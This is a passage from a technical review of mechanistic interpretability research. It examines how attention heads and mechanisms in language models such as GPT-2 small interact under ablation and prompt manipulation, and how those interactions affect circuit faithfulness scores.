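The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response at first, but the response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core. This suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

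### Telling a backup from a counterweight

The paper's definition of a counterweight is broader than the one used so far. It covers any component whose contribution rises as the signal weakens, even one that supports the right answer at every dose. Name mover 10.0 qualifies, with a slope of −0.055, although its job is to copy the right name. A negative slope is therefore not evidence that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. Three tests can separate the two possibilities more clearly:

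| Test | A backup that switches on | A counterweight that relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the intact model | Little change in margin | Margin rises |
| Remove it after the main mechanism | Margin falls | Little change in margin |
| Weaken the main mechanism in steps | Its contribution stays flat, then rises past a threshold | Its contribution rises in proportion from the first step |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the results of the first two tests for several heads in GPT-2 small. As expected of a backup, removing head 10.2 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers had been removed.

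Negative name mover 10.7 mostly opposes the name movers. Removing it from the intact model raised the margin by 1.25. After the name movers were removed, however, removing 10.7 lowered the margin by 0.27, so the head was now helping, possibly because it suppresses whichever name is ahead. With less support for Mary, it may push John down instead.

The effect of backup head 11.2 also changes sign. Removing the head raised the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 once the name movers were gone. Its joint-removal excess with the name movers is about 0.60, the largest of any documented backup, and more than half of that comes from the head no longer lowering the margin. Conditional co-ablation could miss such a head if it used the margin, because the size of the head's effect falls from 0.36 to 0.24.

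Gong and colleagues ran a version of the third test by scaling the name movers' outputs down in steps. The table gives the average extra loss of margin from removing one documented backup at each step:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Extra loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss rises by almost the same amount at each step, which favours a proportional response over a threshold that all the heads share. But these losses are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and heads that switched on abruptly at different points could produce a similar line. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over prompts. To rule out thresholds, researchers would have to examine each head's response on each prompt.

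Whether a component opposes the answer is a separate question from whether it responds in proportion. On average, the documented backups already help the right answer a little in the intact model, and they help more as the name movers weaken. A head could do this without ever switching on or opposing anything. Ahmad and colleagues would call such a head a counterweight, Gong and colleagues would call it a backup, and both descriptions would fit the data.

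### One sign, several causes

The largest excess that Erramilli measured in the name-completion circuit was not between the name movers and their backups. It was between the name movers and the two negative name movers. These are the average results over eight kinds of sentence, with each head's output replaced by its average:

| Heads removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Name movers | −0.304 |
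| Negative name movers | +2.270 |
| Both, as addition predicts | +1.966 |
| Both, as measured | +0.136 |

The joint-removal excess was 1.830, compared with 1.080 for the name movers and the backups. It was larger for every kind of sentence, and also when Erramilli replaced the outputs with zeros.

The cause is *copy suppression*, which McDougall and colleagues (2024) described in detail for head 10.7. The head attends to earlier copies of a token that the model is already predicting, and lowers that token's logit. Removing the negative name movers raises the margin by 2.270 while the name movers are promoting Mary, but by only 0.440 once the name movers have been removed, because there is then much less to suppress.

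Removing only the name movers greatly understates their importance. The damage is 0.304 while the negative heads are working, but 2.134, seven times as much, when the negative heads are already gone. In the intact model, removing the name movers also leaves the negative heads with nothing to oppose, which offsets most of the damage. An analyst who saw only the excess of 1.830 might mistake the negative heads for effective backups.

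Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a positive excess for all eight pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by each negative head, from 1.25 to 0.62 for 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for 11.10. S-inhibition heads help the name movers select Mary, so removing one probably leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. Neither head in any of these pairs acts as a spare for the other.

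A negative excess can have more than one cause too. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, studied single rows of the weight matrices through which MLP layers write their output. Each row controls what the layer adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. In layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, removing row 227 increased the model's loss by 698.9% and removing row 161 increased it by 287.2%, while removing row 749 increased it by only 2.2%. They then removed the rows in pairs:

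| Rows removed | Sum of separate loss increases | Joint loss increase | Joint-removal excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

The first pair did somewhat less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the second did somewhat more. Differences of this size could come from the scale used to measure loss, since a model whose loss has already risen several times over is far from its normal state. In the third result, removing row 749 slightly increases the loss in the intact model, but undoes nearly all of the damage once row 161 has been removed. No monotone rescaling of the loss can remove that reversal.

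Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated all the measurements with separate code, in case a programming error, such as failing to restore the weights between tests, had caused this strange result. They got the same values. They don't propose a mechanism. The two rows' weights point in similar directions, more so than for any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, which is evidence against the rows cancelling each other out. Later layers may instead process the output of row 749 incorrectly unless the output of row 161 accompanies it. Testing this would require tracing how the later activations change.

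The sign of the excess can therefore differ between pairs in a single layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues also found a strongly positive excess in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Removing either of two rows alone increased the model's loss by about 0.02 or less, while removing both increased it by 2.04. This would fit two rows that back each other up, but these figures alone can't confirm that either row performs the other's function.

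### Why studies of the same backup heads disagree

If the eight documented backup heads take over from the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the heads one by one and found that three of the four that most resemble name movers did not matter more. The table shows their results beside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues. A positive excess or a negative slope means that the head contributes more after the name movers' signal weakens.

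| Head | Resembles a name mover | Excess with the name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Yes | +0.009 | Not tested |
| 10.1 | Yes | +0.017 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| 10.6 | Yes | +0.097 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.015 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.028 | Not tested |
| 10.2 | No | +0.260 | −0.084 |
| 11.2 | No | +0.596 | −0.127 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.066 | −0.018 |

The two studies used different prompts and different replacements, yet both found the strongest responses in heads 11.2 and 10.2. Neither head resembles a name mover. 10.2 attends equally to both names, and 11.2 attends more to the repeated name and writes in its favour. These results conflict less with each other than with the idea that the backups are spare name movers.

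Much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether the backups are tested individually or as a group. The eight excesses in the table sum to 1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four-fifths of that. Erramilli removed all eight backups together on the original sentence template and found almost the same value, 1.055. The close match is partly luck, because the group test also includes interactions among the backups. Still, a group can have a large excess with the name movers even if several of its members have almost none.

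Wang and colleagues selected heads for the list by the size of their direct effect after the name movers' removal, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head with a moderate effect all along could qualify. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the name movers, because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so Ahmad and colleagues left them out. The measured direct effects of these two heads can still change a little, because the final normalisation rescales every head's output.

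The studies also replaced the removed outputs with different values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a single prompt with three unrelated names, while Wang and colleagues used averages over such prompts. Erramilli used averages over ordinary prompts with the same template, and Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names. Gong and colleagues mostly used zeros. When they repeated their ranking with three other replacements, the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97, so the choice barely affects which heads rank as backups. It may affect the size of the excess more, because by the dose formula, replacing a name mover's output with its average removes a different share of its signal on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that for head 9.6 this average lay outside the range between the two names' values on 40% of prompts.

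The replacement can't explain every difference. With zeros as the replacement, the figures from Gong and colleagues give an excess of 0.72 between the name movers and the backups as groups, while Erramilli measured 1.27. Removing the name movers alone lowered the margin by 0.28 for Gong and colleagues, but Erramilli's figures imply that it raised the margin by about 0.12. The two experiments differ most clearly in their prompts. Gong and colleagues used one template with the right name always first, whereas Erramilli averaged over four templates and both orders of the names.

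No published study has varied the prompts, the replacement and the grouping together. To find out which of them accounts for the remaining differences, researchers would have to remove each backup separately and then all eight at once, both with the name movers intact and with them removed. They would then have to repeat this on the same prompts with each kind of replacement.

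## Testing agreement and conflict by changing the input

Removing a mechanism can activate backup mechanisms or leave opposing mechanisms with nothing to counteract. An analyst can avoid both problems by leaving the model intact and changing the prompt, so that two mechanisms promote the same answer on some prompts and different answers on others.

### What addition predicts

Suppose mechanism A adds 2 to the margin of whichever name it favours, and mechanism B adds 1. Both favour Mary on an *agreement* prompt, while on a *conflict* prompt A favours Mary and B favours John. The table gives Mary's margin over John under three simple rules, assuming the margin is 0 when neither mechanism favours a name.

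| Prompt | Addition | The stronger one decides | Bonus of 1 for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A favours a name (Mary) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B favours a name (Mary) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Conflict | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows are the neutral conditions, in which one mechanism has nothing to act on. Without them, the test can't fail, because if the effects add, the agreement margin is A + B and the conflict margin is A − B, and some pair of strengths fits any two margins. For example, margins of 4 and 1 fit strengths of 2.5 and 1.5. The neutral prompts measure each strength separately, so the other two margins can differ from the additive prediction. A further prompt on which neither mechanism favours a name gives the baseline, since a model may prefer Mary for unrelated reasons.

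An analyst can't detect reinforcement from conflict prompts, however many they run, because a bonus for agreement never applies when the mechanisms disagree. The conflict margin is therefore 1 with or without the bonus.

Agreement prompts alone are no better, because they can hide that one cue has no effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an extreme case from robot control. One policy completed the instructed task on 98% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but on 0% in scenes where the layout also identified one. As long as the layout and instruction agreed, the policy's behaviour would not have revealed that it was ignoring the instruction.

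The same interaction formula applies, but "present" now means that a mechanism favours an answer. When the mechanisms agree, the interaction is 0 if they add, −1 if the stronger one decides and +1 with the bonus. When they conflict and the stronger one decides, the margin is 2, whereas addition predicts 1. This difference of +1 means that B's opposition had no effect, not that A and B reinforced each other.

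In the neutral prompt, replacing a cue with a filler of the same length is usually better than deleting it, because deletion shortens the prompt and moves every later word. The order of the cues and the correct name also have to vary across prompts. Most importantly, the analyst has to check that each cue drives only one mechanism. In the name-completion circuit, the same four S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, so prompts that set those signals against each other create a conflict between cues but not between groups of heads.

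### Three ways to find the right entity

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how a model answers questions about a list, using prompts designed to separate three mechanisms at once. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

The prevailing view was that models use a *positional mechanism*, which identifies that the question concerns the fourth group and retrieves the answer from it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two more mechanisms. The *lexical mechanism* finds the group that contains "Tim", and the *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer directly to "tea".

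The reflexive mechanism becomes useful when the question mentions the later word and the answer is the earlier one, as in "Who loves tea?". A transformer reads from left to right, so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about the later word "tea", and a search for a "Tim" marked with "tea" would fail. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

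To separate the three, they took activations from a second prompt. In that prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

They copied the residual stream at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first one, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. Each mechanism then favours a different word:

| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer it favours in the first prompt |
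|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea". However, "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, did. So the earlier layer held a pointer, which the model could not follow when its target was missing from the first prompt.

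The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. All nine were tested on two of the tasks, and two models were tested on all ten. The pattern was similar throughout. With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. A plot of its influence against position is U-shaped. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to.

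In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms mattered more. The reflexive mechanism mattered when the answer came first in its group, the lexical one when the answer came last, and both when it was in between. A mechanism's strength therefore varies with position, unlike the fixed 2 and 1 above. An analyst who measures strengths at the start of a list and tests for addition in the middle will find an interaction that comes only from the change of position.

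### A combined model that only adds

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in each group i:

logit(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve N centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position of i_P. Each of the other two terms adds a weight to its own target only, and that weight depends on the target's position. Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

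They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b on a task about musicians, using 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of targets and holding some combinations back for testing. They measured the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The average was 0.95, which the paper reports as 95% agreement. This figure describes how similar the distributions are, not how often the formula picks the model's answer. Results for a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B were between 0.92 and 0.95.

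A uniform guess already scores about 0.5 on this measure, and a formula in which the positional mechanism picks out one exact group scores 0.44. Dropping the bell curve from the full formula lowered its score to about 0.67. Dropping the lexical term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its group (0.94), but lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last. These scores are for the formula with terms left out, so they don't show what the language model would do without the corresponding mechanism.

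The formula has no interaction terms, so each mechanism's weight depends on its own target and not on the other two targets. Its high score is therefore evidence that addition in logits is a good approximation over the full set of combinations. The score is weaker evidence about targets that are close together. With 20 groups, two randomly chosen targets are more than two places apart about three-quarters of the time, so a formula could get the close cases somewhat wrong and still score well.

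### When the targets lie close together

The mechanisms seem to interact when their targets are close together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues held the positional target at group 6 and the reflexive target at group 14, moved the lexical target along the list, and plotted the average logits. When the lexical target was far from the positional one, neither mechanism affected the other. When the two were close, the lexical contribution grew and the positional contribution shrank. When the lexical target was close to the reflexive one, the lexical contribution shrank. The paper calls this "competitive synergy".

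Addition alone could produce this growth, even though it looks like reinforcement. Suppose the positional mechanism adds 2 to its own target and 1.5 to each neighbour, and the lexical mechanism adds 3 to its target. A lexical target at the far end of the list gets 3, while one next to the positional target gets 4.5. The peak is higher because the positional mechanism's bell curve also covers the lexical target, and neither mechanism has changed what it does.

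The two kinds of shrinking are harder to explain by addition. In the same example, addition would leave the positional target at 2 wherever the lexical target was, so a drop below 2 means that one mechanism changed the effect of another. Competition for attention is a plausible cause. The plots cover a few chosen settings and don't include an estimate of the interaction's size, so they show the direction of the effect better than its importance.

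In the agreement condition, two mechanisms point to the same target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2b by making the positional mechanism point to the same entity as either the reflexive or the lexical mechanism, and the model then consistently gave that entity as its answer. But they reported which answer won, and Mary wins under all three rules in the first table whenever both mechanisms favour her, so the result can't distinguish addition from overlap or reinforcement.

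The study also included something close to the neutral condition, in which the lexical or the reflexive mechanism referred to a word that the first prompt didn't contain. The model then fell back on the positional mechanism, and its answers were scattered around the positional target. The study therefore has all the conditions for a full test. Comparing the logits across these conditions, with the targets in the same positions each time, would show whether the effect of agreement is larger or smaller than the sum of the mechanisms' separate effects.

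This experiment tests the model's internals more directly than changing the prompt does, because the patch moves internal information from one run to another. However, the patch moves the whole residual stream at one token. The experiment separates three kinds of information in that stream, but it doesn't show which heads use each kind or whether those heads differ.

### Recalled facts against the prompt

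Another conflict design sets a learned fact against a false statement in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact favours "Apple", while copying from the prompt favours "Google".

They followed both logits through GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Attention affected which logit ended up higher more than the MLP layers did, and most of its effect came from a few heads. In GPT-2 small, two of the heads that helped "Apple" most were 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers of the name-completion circuit. These heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit, so they help the true answer without recalling it. Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" raised the share of prompts on which the true answer had the higher logit from about 4% to about 50%.

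The result therefore depends on the heads that counteract copying, as well as on recall and copying themselves. The study did not include an agreement condition, but if the prompt said that Apple developed the iPhone, the same heads would probably attend to "Apple" and lower its logit. The combined effect of recall and copying would then be less than the sum of their separate effects, even if neither affected the other.

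Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 and confirmed the main findings in both models. But they found much less specialisation among the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The false answer's logit also dropped markedly when the prompt no longer repeated the statement word for word, and changing the heads' attention did not work for every subject area. In some categories, the prompts were not pure conflicts because the subject's name contained the true answer, so copying could support the true answer as well as the false one.

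Earlier work had sorted heads into those that promote recalled facts and those that promote information in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that influential heads could do both, and that the same head could switch roles depending on the type of conflict. An analyst therefore can't assume that a head's strength on one kind of conflict prompt will hold on another.

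### Two assertions about one question

Other studies vary the cues in a prompt and measure only the output. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most complete set of conditions. It gives 27 models multiple-choice questions, preceded by a claim from the user ("The answer is bank, I assume"), a claim from documents ("The answer is bank, documents say"), both or neither. Each claim can be right or wrong.

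Their measure was the KL divergence, in bits, between a model's answer probabilities with the claims and without them. These are the averages for common-sense questions:

| Claims | User alone | Document alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.74 | −1.61 |
| Both wrong | 4.45 | 5.65 | 5.84 | −4.26 |
| User right, document wrong | 1.63 | 5.65 | 2.05 | −5.22 |
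| User wrong, document right | 4.45 | 1.72 | 1.70 | −4.46 |

The interaction is negative in every row, and it was always negative on a set of maths questions too. Li and colleagues conclude that the two sources interfere with each other. That conclusion is hard to support with this measure, for a different reason in each half of the table.

In the conflict rows, a right claim and a wrong claim push the probabilities in opposite directions. KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so we should expect large negative values here if the effects add.

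In the agreement rows, the cause may be a ceiling on the divergence. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 with no claim in the input, and each right claim adds exactly 5 to the log-odds. One claim raises the probability to 0.985, a divergence of 1.60 bits. Two claims raise it to 0.9999, a divergence of 1.74 bits. The divergence can't go above 1.74 from this starting point, because the probability can't go above 1. The interaction is therefore −1.47 bits, although the claims add exactly in log-odds. The averages in the first row of the table show a similar pattern, since the second claim adds almost nothing to an effect that may already have been near its limit.

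Li and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how much each source influences whether the answer is right. The regression has a term for each source but none for their combination, so it assumes that the sources' effects add in log-odds and can't be used to test whether they do. The study recorded the full answer probabilities, so interactions could be calculated directly from the log-odds, which would be more informative.

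Even then, the claims might overlap for a good reason, because the second claim in the agreement prompts usually repeats the first in nearly the same words, and a reader would also learn little from it. The models also relied more on whichever claim came right before the question. On common-sense questions, when the user's claim moved from that position to the start of the prompt, its median share of the models' reliance dropped from 29% to 20%, and the document's share rose from 22% to 36%.

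These results are evidence only about cues, because the study did not examine the models' internals. A single mechanism that processes both claims and responds less to the second would produce the same table as two overlapping mechanisms.

### Two personal cues

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied cues that neither agree nor conflict. They wrote conversations containing cues about a person's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a cultural festival, and then asked for five film recommendations. Some conversations contained cues about two of these attributes. Matching conversations kept the cues about one attribute and replaced the others with neutral remarks, so each attribute had the same number of cues whether it appeared alone or with another.

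They measured the shift by converting plot summaries of the recommended films, and of films recommended after a neutral conversation, into vectors and taking one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets. In the three models they analysed this way, two cues together produced a shift 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two single-cue shifts.

Part of this shortfall could come from ordinary variation. Any change to a conversation can alter a list of five films, even a change unrelated to the person. Suppose this variation alone produces a distance of 0.10, and each cue adds another 0.10. Each single-cue distance is then 0.20, and the two-cue distance is 0.30. The single-cue distances add up to 0.40 because their sum counts the ordinary variation twice, so the two-cue distance appears to be 25% short. The four-run formula avoids this double counting by including a "neither" term, which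 the comparison with a plain sum leaves out.

A second test included the interaction term. GPT-4o labelled each film as associated or not with a particular race, gender or age group, and the researchers calculated the interaction in the share of films with each label. The interaction was close to zero. It was significant in none of the 90 comparisons on one attribute of each pair and in 3 of the 90 on the other, all in Mistral-7B with gender and age cues.

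A list of five films also limits how much two cues can affect the output at once. In Llama-3-8B, conversations that produced more films with a racial association mostly produced fewer with a gender association. A film can carry both labels, but most don't, so films that match one cue leave fewer places for films that match the other. This could make the combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects even if the model processed the two cues independently.

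Unlike Li and colleagues, Yan and colleagues also looked at internal activations. They measured how each cue shifted the residual stream at the last token, in five models, and tried to rebuild the two-cue shift from the two single-cue shifts:

shift with both ≈ α · (shift with cue 1) + β · (shift with cue 2)

If the two cues added exactly, the weights α and β would both be 1 and nothing would be left over. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of cues, the fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for the better of the two cues on its own. The fit fell to about 0.10 when the single-cue shifts came from a different conversation.

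The model's internal state therefore keeps information about both cues in a partly additive form, with about a third of the combined shift left unexplained. This is evidence about the model's representations, but it doesn't show that two separate mechanisms use them. The internal fit and the film distances are also on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that the combination becomes less additive on its way to the output.

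### A name that occurs twice

Agreement can also mean that the same cue occurs twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined the name-completion task in Pythia models during training. Early in training, the models briefly prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. One possible explanation was that they detect the match between the two mentions and give that name an extra boost.

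To test this, they measured a name's logit when the name occurred at both of the subject's positions, at the first only, at the second only, or at neither. A boost for matching names would give a positive interaction. All four were negative:

| Model, at its early low point | Interaction in the name's logit |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, separately trained | −1.250 |
| 160 million parameters, released version | −1.052 |
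| 410 million parameters | −0.803 |
| 1 billion parameters | −0.335 |

Two mentions together raised the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, and the confidence intervals were narrow. Unlike a probability, a logit isn't capped at 1. But this is the logit of only one name, so the interaction doesn't show how much the repetition changed the difference between the two names' logits.

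The result rules out the extra boost but doesn't show what caused the shortfall. The head that opposes the repeated name in the finished model probably wasn't the cause. In the released 160-million-parameter model, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention at this stage and contributed almost nothing to lowering the name's logit.

Shared attention is another possible explanation, because a head that copies the name must divide its attention between two mentions. Dahiya and Blondin compared the models' own attention patterns with patterns that split the same amount of attention equally between the mentions. The effects on the output differed by less than 0.02 on average in each of seven settings, so they saw no need for an additional learned mechanism to protect against repetition. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the −1.250 comes from shared attention.

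The values also can't be assumed to hold for finished models. Disrupting the activations at the second mention raised the margin by 0.95 in the early 160-million-parameter model but lowered it by 4.12 in the fully trained one, so the same cue went from harmful to essential during training. An interaction between the two mentions could change as much.

### Has anyone found reinforcement under agreement?

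None of the studies above clearly shows two mechanisms reinforcing each other when they favour the same answer. The closest result comes from Niwa and colleagues, who opened and closed two routes that carry information about the year. Both routes carry the same clue, so they normally agree, and in one of four models they had a small positive interaction.

Other candidates for an agreement bonus have simpler explanations. The lexical peak near the positional target may be higher only because the positional bell curve adds to it. Tang and colleagues got a larger-than-additive gain from boosting two sets of heads in Qwen3-4B, but they measured it in accuracy, which can make additive effects look like reinforcement. Yan and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, hinting at a Black user instead of a White one raised the share of films with a racial association by 26 points when the other hints suggested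 a woman, and by 10 when they suggested a man. The cues interact, but race and gender hints don't favour the same answer, so this isn't a bonus for agreement.

Successive steps of one route can have strong positive interactions. Corrupting an S-inhibition head does far more damage when the name movers have a name to copy than when they don't. But an S-inhibition head has no effect on the margin without the name movers, so this is not a case of two independent sources agreeing.

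The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that reinforcement is rare, because several of these designs would have missed it. Agreement pushes the output towards the top of its scale, where probabilities and KL divergence have little room to grow. Components that oppose the prediction, such as head 10.7, respond most when a model already strongly predicts a word, which would hide any extra effect of agreement even when measuring the margin. A better search would use weak cues, measure the margin, and start from prompts where the rest of the model slightly favours the other answer.

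### From cues to mechanisms

An analyst can turn a test of cues into a test of mechanisms by changing the prompt and removing a mechanism in the same experiment. With the strengths of 2 and 1 used earlier, the three rules predict different costs for removing A, the stronger mechanism:

| Rule | Cost of removing A in agreement | Cost of removing A in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 → 1, a cost of 2 | 1 → −1, a cost of 2 |
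| The stronger one decides | 2 → 1, a cost of 1 | 2 → −1, a cost of 3 |
| Bonus of 1 for agreement | 4 → 1, a cost of 3 | 1 → −1, a cost of 2 |

If the effects of A and B add, removing A has the same effect whether B agrees with it or not. Removing A has the largest effect in conflict if the stronger mechanism determines the output, and in agreement if the two together produce more than the sum of their separate effects. The comparison doesn't require a separate estimate of B's strength, although a backup for A would reduce the measured effect in both cases.

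Yan and colleagues did part of this. In conversations with two kinds of personal cue, they removed the direction associated with one kind from the residual stream. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films with a gender association by 17 percentage points and left the share with a racial association almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, trying to remove only the influence of race lowered the share of films associated with race by 13 points and the share associated with age by 10. The cues were separate in the text of both conversations, but the researchers could separate their effects inside the model only in Mistral-7B.

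The same experiment can test whether the cue is matched to the right mechanism. With A removed, changing A's cue should no longer change the margin. If it still does, the cue also reaches the output by another route, and the interaction between the two cues is not the same as the interaction between A and B.

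## Testing many mechanisms at once

The tests described so far compare two mechanisms that the analyst has already picked out, but most behaviours involve more than two. A model with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small therefore form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Testing every pair is still feasible in a model of moderate size. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU to remove a set of heads from Llama-3.1-8B and score the result on 120 multiple-choice questions. At that speed, testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take about ten days, and testing every group of three would take nearly ten years. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (AIhub, 2026) calls exhaustive analysis infeasible for this reason. An analyst has to choose which combinations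 to test and what to assume about the rest.

### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from removing any set of components is an exact sum: one term for each component, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Let D be the damage from removing a set. For three components,

D(ABC) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + E(AB) + E(AC) + E(BC) + E(ABC).

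Each pair term E is the joint-removal excess used so far. The last term is whatever the single and pair terms leave unexplained:

E(ABC) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).

Here is an invented example:

| Removed | Damage | Term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2.0 | +0.9 |

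The single removals predict a joint damage of 0.6. Adding the pair terms raises the prediction to 1.1, but the measured damage is 2.0, so the three-way term is 0.9. This term equals the change in the excess between A and B when C is removed, here from 0.5 to 1.4.

Pair tests can miss an effect completely. Suppose A, B and C are identical copies, and any one of them is enough to produce a margin of 1. Removing one or two of them leaves the margin unchanged, so all the single and pair terms are 0 and the three-way term is 1. Real circuits have three-way terms too. Erramilli removed the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers in every combination, and found a three-way term of 0.319 when replacing outputs with averages and 0.601 when replacing them with zeros.

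The sum holds for any model, so the fact that it holds is not evidence about how the model works. Its terms also depend on what replaces the removed outputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define a similar decomposition that averages over many replacements instead of using one. It starts from the model's average output and adds a term for each input, then for each pair of inputs, and so on for larger groups. They apply it to components by treating each component as an input to the rest of the model.

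Their worked example is a function that multiplies two inputs, x and y. Suppose the inputs vary independently, with averages of 1 and 2, and take the values 3 and 5 on the prompt under study. The output of 15 then splits into four parts:

- the average output, 1 × 2 = 2
- the part due to x alone, (3 − 1) × 2 = 4
- the part due to y alone, 1 × (5 − 2) = 3
- the interaction, (3 − 1) × (5 − 2) = 6

If a function only adds its inputs, the interaction between them is zero. MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

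### What interactions do to circuit scores

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its *faithfulness*, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they remove everything outside the circuit. This removes many components at once, so the result includes every interaction among them. In GPT-2 small, 118 heads lie outside the name-completion circuit, and they form 6,903 pairs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuit, the other heads, and both, using values from prompts with three unrelated names:

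| Heads removed | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144, as addition predicts | 6.19 |
| All 144, as measured | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Removing the other heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was in place but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone, so the joint-removal excess was −2.52.

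A likely explanation is that the heads outside the circuit favour the wrong name. Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 on this task. If these prompts are similar, removing every head leaves a margin near zero, as we would expect when no head carries information about which name is right, but removing only the circuit leaves a margin of about −1.2.

This makes it hard to say how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. If the analyst keeps only the circuit, it preserves 2.24 of the 3.68 that all the heads contribute together, or 61%. If the analyst removes only the circuit, the loss is 129% of that total. The difference between the two percentages is the interaction, and a faithfulness score alone doesn't reveal it. (The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for this circuit isn't directly comparable, because they replaced outputs with averages.)

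A circuit can also get a good faithfulness score either because the components outside it (its complement) do nothing or because they have large effects that cancel. An analyst can tell whether the circuit works independently or relies on the rest of the model with only three runs besides the intact one: one with the circuit removed, one with its complement removed, and one with both removed. To find effects that cancel within the complement, the analyst would have to divide it further.

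### Opposite signs in one small group

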